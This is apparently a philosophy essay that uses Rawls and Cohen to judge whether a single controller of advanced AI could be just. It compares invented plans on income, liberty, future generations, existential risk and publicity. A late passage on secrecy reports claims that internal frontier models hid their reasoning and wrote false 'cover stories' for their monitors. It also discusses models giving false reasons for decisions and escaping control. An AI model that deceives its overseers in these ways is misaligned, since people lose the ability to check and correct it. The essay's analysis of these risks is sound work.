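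In §48 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls considers a fixed tax on natural talent, which the gifted would owe whatever job they took. He rejects it because it would force them into well-paid work and might make it hard for them to practice their religion or take worthy but low-paid jobs. A society therefore can't compel a brilliant engineer to build AI. But owning data centers is not a basic liberty, so a legislature may require an owner to sell them at a fair price.

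Suppose the public did this and hired other people to do the work, raising Plan C's payments from $85,000 to $92,000. Plan B's advantage would be only $8,000 even on the lax reading, because the law could overcome most of the controller's refusal. Only $3,000 would depend on work that he alone could do and that nobody may force him to do. The real figure could be much larger if the staff left with him, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

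### The reasons developers give

No AI company has asked for the whole of Plan B, but companies do give reasons for keeping control of what they build. One reason is that investors require it. *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024) defended a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, on the grounds that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The company can truthfully report what its investors will accept, as the parents can truthfully report the kidnapper's price. But this "need" is a condition the investors set themselves, and it turned out to be flexible. In May 2025, after talks with two state attorneys general, OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control, and its investors went along with this.

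Anthropic's plan to list its shares would also separate investment from control, because public shareholders would have a minority of the votes on most matters. If people will buy such shares, a company can raise a great deal of money without giving control to the people who invest. That weakens the claim that private investors must have control, although it doesn't show that they would accept control by the public.

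Companies also appeal to speed. In its March 2025 proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI argued that burdensome state laws could give Chinese developers an advantage. Complying with a law takes time even when a company is willing, but how much time depends partly on whether the company cooperates.

Anthropic's claim that its founders are especially well suited to guard its mission is about their ability. If the claim is true, as it may be, a public body would have good reason to appoint them. But the claim would support giving them control that nobody could take away only if they were unable or unwilling to use their abilities under anyone else's authority.

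| Reason | What may be a fact about the world | What may be the speaker's own terms |
|---|---|---|
| Return on investment | Chips and electricity are expensive, and someone has to pay for them | Investors or founders won't take part without control |
| Speed | Votes and reviews take time | Managers cooperate slowly with reviewers |
| Safety | The present leaders may understand the risks best | They would leave rather than answer to anyone |
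| Rivals | Others will build the AI if this developer stops | This developer won't stop even if the others do |

One way to tell whether a developer's condition is a demand for control is to ask whether he would be satisfied if somebody else enforced it. A developer who wants every model tested before release should be content with a law that requires the tests. If he still refuses to work unless he decides which models pass, he is asking for control as well as safety.

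### When every developer points to the others

The argument from rivals is harder to classify. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Any one developer has to treat what the others will do as a fact and plan around it, even if he regrets it.

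But the others can say the same about him. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher salaries used to warn that "academics will go abroad" when they meant that they would go themselves. A leading developer who says "AI is coming regardless" can be doing the same thing, because his own work is part of the reason it is coming.

Suppose each of five developers honestly says that it would accept public control if the other four did. Each is right that it can't end the race by stopping alone, but the five could end it together, so whether it continues is their collective choice. Cohen holds that if one person couldn't justify causing some result, a member of a group that causes it can't escape the demand for justification merely by being one of many. The comparison with kidnappers is unfair to a developer that makes the race less dangerous by taking part. Such a developer is more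 like someone who joins the kidnappers because he will feed the child better than the others would. That may do some good, provided his joining doesn't also encourage them. But he still owes the parents his help in getting the child back, and he can't reasonably ask them for a share of the ransom.

A developer can show good faith by supporting a rule that binds everyone. A developer who cites his rivals while fighting a law that would restrain all of them is choosing his own terms, not having them forced on him by competition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI thereby treated competition as something that could change, but the promise is weak evidence of good faith because OpenAI would decide for itself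 whether a rival's values were good enough.

Some rivals may be in countries that no such law can reach. Everyone at home, including the public, has to take their existence as given, and it may be a good reason to keep building. But it isn't a reason to have a controller whom nobody can remove, since the project in Plan C could compete with the same rivals. The defender would have to show that accountability slows a project enough to lose the race. If so, goodwill can't remove that disadvantage, just as it can't remove the $5,000 cost.

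### Replies that work better for pay than for power

Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure, so some of his defenders say people may bargain for whatever they can get within just institutions. Cohen's main reply, according to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the basic structure matters because it affects people's lives so profoundly, and that a society's prevailing attitudes also have profound effects.

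Even someone who thinks Cohen is wrong about salaries can object to a controller's demand for control. A manager who asks for a higher salary is acting within the rules, while a controller who asks that nobody be able to remove him wants to change them. Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, draws this distinction between acting within the basic structure and acting on it, and says that citizens who act on it ought to shape it to fit the two principles.

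Free choice of occupation is a stronger defense of high pay. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, examines Cohen's example of a woman, whom Lang calls Sarah. She would most like to be a doctor for £50,000 a year, then a gardener for £20,000, and then a doctor for £20,000. The community needs doctors far more than gardeners, but it seems that it cannot have equal pay, benefit from her medical work and respect her freedom all at once. Cohen answers that it can if Sarah freely chooses to be a doctor for £20,000 because she thinks it is right. Lang replies that a moral duty to take a particular job narrows her freedom even if she accepts the duty willingly, and that Rawls has good reason to leave such choices to her. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, likewise thinks that citizens of a Rawlsian society can justify to one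 another their acceptance of unequal pay.

Lang seems right that Sarah may choose to garden, and by the same reasoning the controller may resign and do the same. But Sarah is choosing among jobs that her society offers. Her freedom doesn't entitle her to a new job in which she alone decides, without appeal, who in the country gets medical care. A company has an even weaker claim because it has no career to choose or life to fulfill, though its employees do and may leave.

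Cohen accepts that people may favor their own interests to a reasonable extent, even if the badly off do somewhat worse as a result. Scheffler calls this an "agent-centered prerogative". Cohen thinks it is too modest to justify great wealth alongside great poverty, and he distinguishes it from the lax reading, which lets people take whatever the market and the tax system allow. The prerogative protects a person's control over her own life, so it could excuse a tired founder for working shorter hours under Plan C, and perhaps for asking for more money. It doesn't cover having the final say over other people's lives. Companies don't have such a prerogative, although their shareholders do, and a pensioner who depends on the dividends may reasonably want them to continue.

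Estlund argues that if Cohen allows self-interest, he must allow several other motives as well. In one example, Paul earns $30,000 running a restaurant and would love to be a doctor in a poor area. He would do it for about the same pay if his brother Peter, who has long kept house for both of them, didn't want to be a musician. Paul holds out for $100,000, which is enough to let Peter become one. Others might want higher pay to send their children to college or keep an aging mother at home. Estlund concludes that people who care sincerely about the poor could still produce a lot of inequality, and that nobody knows how much. He thinks the fair value of the political liberties may limit inequality more than the difference principle does.

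This reply helps a controller most, because many developers say they want control for moral reasons. Suppose he honestly believes that any successor would misuse the AI. Cohen's picture of selfish managers doesn't fit him, and he may certainly refuse to build something he considers too dangerous. But Paul's demand costs other people money, and they remain free to decide how much to pay him. The controller's demand takes away their power to decide, based on moral beliefs they may not share, so his sincere conscience can justify resigning much more easily than ruling.

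### Rules that people can check

Andrew Williams offers a different defense of Rawls in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998). He argues that principles of justice govern public rules, where people can know what the rules require and whether others are following them. An expectation that talented people will not ask for too much doesn't meet this condition, because nobody else can tell whether Sarah's extra £30,000 makes up for a real burden or reflects a mild preference for gardening. Cohen replied that people can share a duty without being able to check who fulfills it, as Britons did in the Second World War when they expected one another to do their bit.

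Williams's point is a serious problem for the split of the $15,000. Only the controller knows how hard he would work under Plan C, and he has a strong incentive to exaggerate his reluctance. A society could never confirm that his refusal accounts for $10,000 rather than $2,000. But it can check, at least roughly, whether people follow a rule that nobody may hold the most advanced AI without appeal, by looking at who appoints and removes the project's heads. Publicity is therefore a better defense of high pay against Cohen's objection than of sole control.

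Andrew Lister's *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) defends part of Rawls's position by arguing that some duties of justice depend on reciprocity. People may not have to give up an advantage if others in the same position keep theirs. A developer could argue from this that he need not accept public control until his rivals do. But Lister adds that some duties don't depend on reciprocity, because people owe them to third parties as well. A duty to let the public remove the people who govern it seems to be one of these, since the developer owes it to the public, which has done nothing to release him from it.

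### Whether to pay anyway

Cohen accepts that society may sometimes be right to meet such demands. Parents are often right to pay a kidnapper, and Cohen thinks it could be reckless to withdraw high pay from people who really will not work without it. He treats the lax principle as one of "damage limitation" in a society that is not fully just. He also thinks the poor need not be irrational if they turn the offer down. Strikers sometimes hold out longer than the extra wages are worth, because they won't cooperate with something they consider unfair.

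If the controller's effort is worth $10,000 a year to each of the 68 million people in the poorest fifth, they could afford to pay him generously under Plan C. A salary of $1 billion a year would cost each of them about $15, and the law could limit how much of it he spent on politics. If he accepted, Plan B's advantage would fall to about $5,000 even on the lax reading. If he turned down every salary and insisted on control, the public would know that he wanted something other than money. If the salary turned out to be too high, the public could change his contract the following year, but it could not take back the control he would have under Plan B.

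## Concentrating AI development for the sake of future generations

A controller who can't justify Plan B to people alive now might appeal to the interests of their descendants. He could say that concentrating AI development will make later generations far richer, or that it will prevent a disaster that would leave them oppressed or keep them from existing at all. Rawls's view of what generations owe one another gives these two claims very different weight.

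### What each generation has to save

In a growing economy, the poor of the earliest generations are the worst off, and nobody born later can send anything back to them. If the difference principle applied between generations, it would require early generations to save little or nothing. Their descendants might then never have the schools, courts and industries that make equal liberty effective.

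In §44 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls therefore adds a just savings principle, which sets the share of its output that a society should save at each level of wealth. The rate is low for poor societies and rises as saving becomes easier. The savings include factories and machines, as well as the knowledge, culture and skills needed for just institutions. This principle limits the difference principle, so society makes its least advantaged members as well off as it can after setting aside the required savings.

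Once just institutions are firmly established and people can effectively use all the basic liberties, the required net saving falls to zero. People still have to replace worn-out machines and teach their children, but they don't owe their descendants a higher standard of living. Rawls says that this final stage need not be one of great abundance, and that wealth beyond some point is more likely to be a hindrance.

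It is less clear why the representatives in the original position would agree to save anything for later generations. They know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Whatever earlier generations saved, they would be better off saving nothing. In 1971 Rawls assumed that they represented family lines and cared about their immediate descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected that this built the conclusion into the premises. In *Political Liberalism* and §49 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls dropped the assumption and instead required the representatives to choose a savings rate that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

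This version has problems too. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, points out that it could require a very demanding rate of saving, because people might want their ancestors to have saved enormous amounts. He also suggests that self-interested representatives would have a reason to save if they treated their own choice as evidence of what other generations chose. Deciding to save nothing would then be bad news, because it would suggest that earlier generations had saved nothing for them.

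Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, worries about the first generation to save, which gives something up and inherits nothing. He thinks the representatives would risk being that generation because the sacrifice is small and the possible gain is large. But he argues that the same reasoning would lead them to prefer a principle that requires some growth in every generation, with no end point. If he is right, later generations have a claim to more wealth than Rawls allowed.

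### A richer generation without equal liberty

Suppose that incomes under Plan B grow by 4% a year and incomes under Plan C by 2%. After 30 years, the poorest fifth would have these yearly incomes:

| Invented plan | First generation | Second generation | Can the second generation remove those in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $100,000 | $324,000 | No |
| C | $85,000 | $154,000 | Yes |

Under Plan B, each person in the poorest fifth of the second generation gets $170,000 a year more than under Plan C. On Rawls's view, the first generation doesn't owe them this money. If Plan C's institutions are just, the first generation isn't required to save anything on net, and it would meet its duty to the second generation even if incomes stayed at $85,000.

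Picchio's principle wouldn't justify Plan B either. He asks only for gradual growth that burdens no generation heavily, which Plan C provides, and he still ranks the basic liberties above saving. Few societies have fully just institutions yet, so a defender of Plan B might reply that they should still be accumulating wealth. But on this argument, extra wealth is useful only if it helps to establish those institutions, and Plan B leaves out the one that lets people remove their rulers. Rawls also counts knowledge and skills as capital, and people who have never governed themselves may not know how to, so the second generation might even inherit less capital under Plan B.

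John Maynard Keynes gave a historical version of the argument from wealth. He thought nineteenth-century Europe built up its capital so quickly because most of the new income went to rich people who preferred investing it to spending it. A controller who lives modestly and puts his profits into data centers might claim to be doing the same. Rawls answers in §46 that such a defense has to show that the people who bear the injustice would be even worse off without it, however much later generations gain. Keynes could perhaps show this for nineteenth-century workers, but a defender of Plan B can't, because the people who bear its injustice could live under Plan C instead.

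Another defense is that the second generation has no grounds for complaint. As Mogensen notes, different rates of saving lead people to have children at different times and with different partners, so after enough generations the two plans might have no people in common. Someone born under Plan B can't say that she would have been freer under Plan C, because she wouldn't have existed. Rawls's principles, however, are used to compare the positions that institutions create, whoever occupies them. An heir to Plan B is a subject, and the first generation could have left its heirs the position of an equal citizen.

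The priority of liberty therefore applies across generations, at least when the alternative is wealth. The savings principle limits the difference principle but not the first principle. In §33, Rawls says that people who choose for their descendants should secure equal liberty for them, because a choice that affects other people's liberty must, if possible, seem reasonable to them once they come of age. A parent who voted for Plan B could show her daughter the $324,000, but she would find it harder to explain why her daughter may never vote on who controls the AI.

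The priority of liberty can also require the present generation to make sacrifices. *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) explains why Rawls could ask poor early generations to save. Saving costs them income but helps create institutions that protect everyone's basic liberties, which Rawls ranks above income.

### Whether the present poor should pay for growth

That explanation works only until just institutions exist. Gaspart and Gosseries (2007) argue in *Are generational savings unjust?* that, once they do, Rawlsians should in principle consider it unjust for a generation to leave the next one either more or less than it received. Gosseries says that when a generation leaves more, the victims are its poorest members, because the surplus could have gone to them.

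Suppose that the investment behind Plan C's 2% growth costs each person in the poorest fifth of the first generation $10,000 a year. Without the investment, people in the poorest fifth would each have $95,000 a year in both generations. With it, they would have $85,000 in the first and $154,000 in the second. A society that wanted the worst-off people of any generation to do as well as possible would choose $95,000 for both. The objection is even stronger against a controller who pays people less now to make their grandchildren rich.

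Rawls's text partly supports this view. If only the saving requirement limits the difference principle between generations, and the required saving is zero, whatever remains should go to the present poor. But Rawls also says that a society may save more for other purposes, which seems to allow what Gaspart and Gosseries forbid. In *Gosseries on Intergenerational Savings*, Vrousalis (2014) doubts that Gosseries interprets Rawls correctly and finds the interpretation implausible in its own right.

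Gaspart and Gosseries allow exceptions and accept that growth can be compatible with putting the worst off first. For example, an AI that cures a disease for today's patients also leaves the cure to everyone born later, and today's poor give up nothing for it. Gosseries adds that people who foresaw an earthquake that would harm only the next generation would have to save more to compensate for it. By the same reasoning, a society that expects dangerous AI in 30 years should pay for precautions now, even if some of the money would otherwise have gone to its poorest members.

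Longtermists would reject the limit on saving for a different reason. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, or, in its strong form, the key priority. The argument depends largely on how many people could live in the future. Schmidt's *The Freedom of Future People* (2023) cites estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that start at 10^14 future people and rise to 10^45 if humanity settles space or creates artificial persons. Even the lowest figure is about 12,000 future people for each person alive today. If we simply add up their gains, the total can outweigh almost any loss to the present poor.

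Rawls anticipated this in §44, where he objected that a utilitarian calculation could demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the benefit of much richer ones. Mogensen cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the best rate of saving is at least two thirds of output, which Arrow found unacceptable. At that rate, someone with $85,000 would have about $28,000 left to live on.

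Rawls can't argue that future people matter less because they live later, since he rejects that idea in §45. He disagrees with longtermists about adding up benefits across people. He wouldn't let a thousand rich people's gains outweigh one poor person's claim today, whether the thousand are alive now or born in 2300. Floris (2026) takes a position between Rawls and the longtermists. He thinks distant future people already have rights, though less stringent ones than living people have, and that respecting those rights should still be a key moral priority.

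### Preventing extinction or permanent tyranny

The case for concentration is much stronger if one controller would prevent extinction or permanent tyranny. The purpose of saving for future generations is to secure just institutions, and either disaster would destroy them. This argument is also based on protecting people's lives and liberties, so Rawls's ranking of liberty above wealth doesn't defeat it.

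In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons make this kind of argument within Rawls's theory. They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and use the two moral powers. Irreversible universal oppression would count. Representatives who don't know when they will live would want earlier generations to have prevented such a catastrophe. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy is always the best way to prevent one, because voters know little about complex risks, often reason badly about politics and reward politicians for quick results.

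One might object that the representatives have nothing to fear, because they know that their generation exists and so its ancestors can't have let humanity die out. Porter and Gibbons reply that we have duties to later generations because society is a fair scheme of cooperation over time, and that the danger threatens living people too. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century.

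They conclude that the representatives have some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to stop requiring democracy and let societies experiment with other systems, such as government by citizens chosen by lot. But they exclude autocratic rule and keep all of Rawls's other requirements, including liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Plan B doesn't fit their proposal because a society would have no power to end the experiment and so couldn't learn from it.

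Rawls shares part of their worry about democracy. In §45 he concedes that voters can do irreversible damage to future generations, who aren't there to object. He says that in a serious case citizens may refuse to comply, and an official may even try to get around the public's decision. This could excuse an engineer who refused to work on a reckless project that most voters supported. But Rawls is describing people who still accept a democratic constitution, while a controller under Plan B replaces it.

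If putting AI under one controller lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, a longtermist could count that as 100 billion lives saved on average, about 12 times the number of people now alive. For Rawls, however many lives are at stake, living people may have less than equal liberty only if they could accept it for the sake of their other liberties. They might accept some loss of political liberty to avoid being killed, under the limits that apply to any emergency. It is much less clear that they must accept such a loss to prevent a danger that threatens only people born centuries later, and Rawls doesn't discuss that case.

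### When control passes to the next controller

If the controller's power never ends, Plan B may cause the permanent tyranny that its defender wants to prevent. Dictators have always died, and their deaths have sometimes given their subjects a chance to change the system. Schmidt warns that a leader with superintelligent AI might entrench his power beyond his lifetime. The leader could name an heir whom the AI would obey, or tell the AI to enforce his wishes after his death. Schmidt also cites Bryan Caplan's worry that centralizing political power worldwide makes lasting totalitarian rule more likely.

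Suppose, as before, that public control of the project would raise the chance of a fatal catastrophe during a ten-year transition from 10% to 14%, so Plan B prevents 4 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that the first controller is trustworthy, but each successor has a 5% chance of being a tyrant whom nobody can ever remove. If humanity survives the transition, which has a 90% chance, the first handover adds a risk of

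0.90 × 5% = 4.5 percentage points.

If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, and each succession has a 5% chance of putting a tyrant in power, then a single succession creates more risk than Plan B prevented. If the chance is only 1%, the total risk exceeds what Plan B prevented by the fifth succession. At 5%, the chance that a tyrant has taken over after ten successions is about 40%.

These figures leave out the possibility that an elected head in Plan C might also use the AI to stay in power forever, so only the difference in risk between the plans counts. They also leave out the disasters Plan B might prevent after the first ten years if new technologies keep creating new ways to destroy humanity. But the risk of a bad successor also lasts as long as the plan does, and a society that gets one cannot recover.

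Schmidt thinks freedom now and freedom later usually go together. Institutions tend to persist, partly because the people who benefit from them keep them going, so a period of dictatorship is a poor way to reach a free society. He also thinks later generations will probably know more than we do about their own problems, which is a reason to leave them able to reverse our decisions. These points count heavily against control with no end date, though they don't prove that temporary control could never be worth the risk.

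A controller could answer much of this objection by accepting a time limit that he couldn't alter, after which only an elected legislature could renew his power. The second generation would then inherit its political liberties along with the AI. Without such a limit, the descendants he claimed to protect would also have less than equal liberty, even long after the original danger had passed.

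## Whether people could live with the arrangement once they understood it

Even if the controller in Plan B pays every year and treats everyone well, people still have to live under his final say. Rawls rejects principles of justice that people could not keep to, that they would abandon if they knew the reasons behind them, or that they would follow only out of fear. His three tests for these failures are the strains of commitment, publicity and stability.

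The tests apply to principles, so Plan B needs a principle behind it. One candidate is that a single actor should have the final say over the most advanced AI, without appeal, whenever this makes the worst off as rich as possible. In §23 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls rules out principles that name a beneficiary, such as "everyone is to serve Pericles", and principles that use a description rigged to fit one person. This principle passes that check, even if only one living person could qualify.

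### A promise that nobody could take back

In §29, Rawls says that an agreement is valid only if the parties can honor it in all the circumstances they can foresee. The agreement in the original position is permanent, so a representative has to ask whether the person she represents could keep to it even in the worst position it allows. If not, she isn't agreeing in good faith.

Section 38 of *Justice as Fairness* describes two reactions to excessive strain. Some people become resentful and ready to protest violently. Others withdraw into private life, grow cynical and stop thinking of society's principles as their own. People with $100,000 a year seem unlikely to protest violently, but withdrawal is a real danger under Plan B because nothing they conclude about public affairs can change the controller's decisions.

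Rawls doubts that anyone could sincerely promise to accept a lifelong loss of freedom for the sake of a greater good that other people enjoy. This doesn't quite describe the poorest fifth, who receive the money themselves. It better describes the other four fifths, who number 272 million in a country of 340 million. Compared with Plan C, Plan B would leave each of them $30,000 a year poorer and without political liberty.

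The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Strains of Commitment* (2015) that this test works independently of the maximin rule, which most commentators doubt. This matters when a defender of Plan B says a cruel controller is very unlikely. Low odds may satisfy someone comparing gambles, but a person who agrees to Plan B also promises to obey a cruel controller if one arrives, and she may know she couldn't keep that promise.

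Rawls adds that the strains would be irrelevant if every available option carried similar risks. An elected head under Plan C might also become a tyrant, but he would have to break the agreement to do it, and nobody would have promised to put up with him. A cruel controller under Plan B could do a great deal of harm using only the powers people had agreed to give him.

### Whether the controller could keep paying

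A representative might also be acting for the future controller, who would have to pay the poorest fifth $6.8 trillion a year even though he would need neither their work nor their consent. Under the invented formula used earlier, the controller could take an extra $500 billion a year at a cost of $10,000 to each of them. Rawls uses the term "conflict segment" for the range in which one group can gain only at the other's expense. He describes the difference principle as an agreement to stay out of that range, but the controller could enter it whenever he liked.

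In §37 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls accepts that the better off have the most reason to renegotiate the terms of cooperation. He expects them not to because they see themselves as equal citizens in a scheme that benefits everyone, know how much they have already gained from luck, and value the trust that constant bargaining would destroy. A controller whose machines do all the work gets no benefit from the scheme and has nobody to bargain with. He may still recognize his luck, but his payments to everyone else then depend almost entirely on his conscience.

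The controller's defender can reply that the payments would cost him little, and might add that secure power tends to improve people. If AI produced $680 trillion a year, payments of $6.8 trillion would be only 1% of it. However, the difference principle requires the payments to rise above $100,000 as output grows, for as long as this helps the worst off. A promise of a fixed $100,000 would be easy to keep but would soon fall short of the principle used to defend Plan B. To satisfy that principle, the controller would have to pay as much as possible, year after year, to people who can do nothing in return, and a promise to do so would be much harder to keep. Some controllers might do it gladly, but Plan C depends less on finding such a person because the public can replace a head who tries to cut the payments.

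### Whether a guaranteed minimum is enough

Waldron doubts that the strains of commitment support the difference principle at all. In *Socioeconomic Rights and Theories of Justice* (2011), he reports that many critics find it odd to keep giving the worst off priority even when everybody lives in luxury. The parties might instead adopt a principle that requires inequalities to benefit the worst-off group only when that group falls below a certain level of deprivation. This would protect everyone from hunger and homelessness, the material outcomes that people could least promise to bear.

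Waldron had made a version of this argument in 1986, and it changed Rawls's mind on one point. Rawls had suggested that people who combine utilitarianism with a minimum income may be unknowingly using the difference principle to set the minimum. He later conceded that Waldron's minimum, based on essential human needs, was a distinct idea. He also granted that it would prevent violent resentment, but not that it would prevent withdrawal. He thought the least advantaged would see themselves as full members of society only if they could see how other people's greater advantages also benefit them. Pomona College's *Social minimum*, a set of class notes, records a similar reply to Waldron, that commitment means wholehearted acceptance of the social order and not just the absence of a revolution.

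Waldron's argument gives Plan B only limited support. If Waldron is right, nobody with $100,000 a year faces unbearable poverty, but neither does anyone with $85,000, or even the $40,000 of Plan A, so there is no longer a special reason to prefer the plan with the highest minimum. Once the poorest no longer have strict priority, Plan B's average income, the lowest of the three, also counts against it. And the rival theory that Rawls discusses combines the minimum with equal basic liberties, including the fair value of the political liberties, because a minimum income alone does nothing about the strain of having no say.

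### What people would have to know

For Rawls, publicity means that the parties choose principles on the assumption that everyone will know them. §35 of *Justice as Fairness* distinguishes three levels of publicity. At the first, citizens know the principles and have good reason to believe their institutions satisfy them. At the second, they also know the general facts about society that support the choice of those principles. At the third, the full justification is available to anyone who wants to study it, although Rawls expects few people will.

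Immanuel Kant had proposed a simpler test, on which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. In his examples, a maxim fails if announcing it would defeat its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) notes that, awkwardly for this test, a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels, because the announcement does him no harm. The stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims pass. A controller with the most advanced AI could therefore pass Kant's test by publishing nearly everything.

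Rawls's version of the test is harder to pass because the public has to be able to accept the reasons for the arrangement, not merely be unable to act on them. The controller can openly say that Plan B pays the poorest fifth $15,000 more than Plan C. But if most of this gap exists only because he would work less hard under public control, he has to say that too, and people may find the arrangement much harder to accept.

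A controller might prefer to hide how the arrangement works. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that an action could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A controller who reasoned this way might set up citizens' panels with no real influence because he thinks people are happier when they believe they govern themselves. Even if the panels did make people happier, citizens would be wrong about how their own institutions work, so the arrangement would fail at Rawls's first level of publicity.

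### Secrecy about the strongest AI models

In late November 2026, the public knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far stronger than the ones they sold. Mills reports, for example, that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Much of what the public knew about the dangers came from unnamed insiders. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

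Secrecy of this kind can be compatible with publicity. Police don't announce the date of a raid, and few people think this makes the raid unjust. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even this could be acceptable if the public can debate the permitted grounds for secrecy and procedures exist to check how officials use them. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) similarly argues that self-government permits some secrecy, but he wants adversarial practices that let others challenge secrets that lack a good justification.

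So secrecy for the sake of security doesn't fail Rawls's test just because it is secrecy. A public reason is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because "security" can cover almost anything. It helps to ask whether people need the hidden fact in order to judge the arrangement itself:

| What the controller keeps secret | Possible public reason | Compatible with publicity? |
|---|---|---|
| Details that would help someone steal a model | Thieves could misuse it | Yes, with independent checks |
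| The date of a security test | Advance warning would spoil the test | Yes, if the results come out later |
| How often models have escaped control | The news could cause panic | No, if the danger is his reason for having sole control |
| Who can give the models orders | Enemies could target those people | Names perhaps, but not the rules about who has this authority |

Under Plan C, inspectors who answer to the legislature could examine the secret material and report whether the stated reason was true, whereas under Plan B the controller could dismiss any inspector who disagreed with him. The same secret might therefore be acceptable under Plan C but not under Plan B.

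Models can also give false reasons for their decisions. Suppose an AI rejects a family's application for public housing and gives a reason that played no part in its decision. The controller may publish that reason in good faith, but the public still won't know the real one. Until researchers can tell whether a model's stated reasons are its actual reasons, a society that leaves such decisions to AI can't be sure that it meets the publicity condition, whoever is in control.

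### Supporting the arrangement or only obeying it

Rawls calls a conception of justice stable if people who grow up under institutions that satisfy it come to support them from a sense of justice strong enough to resist ordinary temptations. In §75 of *A Theory of Justice*, he traces this sense of justice to reciprocity. When we see that other people intend to act for our good, we come to care about theirs, and we become attached to institutions in the same way.

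This seems to favor a benevolent controller, since children who grew up with his free doctors and tutors might become very fond of him. But affection for a ruler isn't yet a sense of justice, which is an attachment to principles that people could also use to criticize him. In §76, Rawls says that a sense of justice is stronger when people receive unconditional care, understand the reasons for the rules and find the ideals behind them attractive. The controller's care depends on his continuing goodwill, and he doesn't have to give anyone reasons. A school that taught children to see themselves as free and equal citizens would also teach them to ask why they can't remove him, so Plan B might be more stable if schools avoided the subject.

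AI surveillance would make order easy to keep, even among people with no sense of justice. Suppose someone can gain $1,000 by breaking a rule and would pay a $5,000 penalty if caught. If she cares only about money, she obeys when the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Surveillance that raised this chance from 10% to 99% would make her obey and assure her that her neighbors were obeying too. Thomas Hobbes gave his sovereign the same role, and in §76 Rawls describes how mutual trust and a shared sense of justice could keep order instead.

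§55 of *Justice as Fairness* rejects the idea that stability is just a matter of finding effective persuasion or penalties. Rawls wants "reasoned and informed allegiance". From the outside, it can look the same as obedience, so we have to ask what would happen if conditions changed:

- If the surveillance failed for a month, would people still follow the rules?
- If they could hear the controller's critics and use an assistant that he didn't build, would they still approve of him?
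- If their $100,000 were guaranteed for life whatever they said, would they still defend the arrangement?

A society under Plan C could also fail these tests if its public project monitored everyone. But it could run the experiment, whereas the controller has little reason to run it and nobody else could make him.

### Envy and resentment

Stability also depends on whether the arrangement would make people destructively envious. A controller who keeps $1 trillion a year has ten million times the income of someone in the poorest fifth. In §80 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defines envy as hostility toward others for being better off, even when their advantages take nothing from us, and a willingness to make them worse off even if we have to give something up. He usually considers envy a vice but calls it excusable when a gap is so large that it damages people's self-respect and nobody could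 reasonably expect them to feel otherwise.

According to §81, hostile envy is most likely when people lack confidence in their own worth and feel powerless, when daily life often reminds them painfully of their lower position, and when they see no constructive way to improve it. Plan B would limit the daily reminders, because the income gap between neighbors is at most $10,000, compared with $55,000 under Plan C, and most people would never meet the controller. But they would have no power over his decisions and no legitimate way to change that, and attacking him would be hopeless. Rawls mentions resignation and apathy as the alternative to hostility, and they seem more likely here.

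Much of what a defender might dismiss as envy would be resentment. Rawls treats resentment as a moral feeling, so people who express it must show that an institution is unjust or that someone has wronged them. The controller's yacht may take nothing from anyone, but his sole authority deprives others of the final say, since only one party can have it. Rawls makes a related point about peasant societies in which people believe that total wealth is fixed. If they were right, he says, justice would require equal shares, and what looks like envy there may be resentment.

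### People who have no interest in politics

All three tests may seem to assume that people care a great deal about public life, when many care more about private pursuits. A woman who ignores politics under Plan C could ignore it just as happily under Plan B, and it seems unfair to call her withdrawn and cynical.

The charge is strongest against publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three arguments for publicity in Rawls's work. The first is that people have an interest in political autonomy, which means understanding and endorsing the rules they live under. The second is that sustaining just institutions together is a kind of civic friendship. The third is that people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just. Critics such as Joseph Raz and Steven Wall deny that the interest in autonomy is weighty, and the gardener may not want civic friendship. The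 argument from support doesn't depend on her tastes, but it matters less under Plan B if AI can keep order without anyone's support.

A Rawlsian can answer that the gardener need not love politics to want the option of taking part. If the authorities decide to build a data center on her garden, under Plan C she can organize her neighbors against it and vote against the people responsible. Under Plan B, she can only hope that the controller spares it. This reply works only for people who might someday want to use the option. Someone else might think of government as a service, like the water supply, and want only that it run well. She could understand Plan B perfectly and still live contentedly under it. To object on her behalf, Rawls has to rely on his view of citizens as free and equal, which she may not share.

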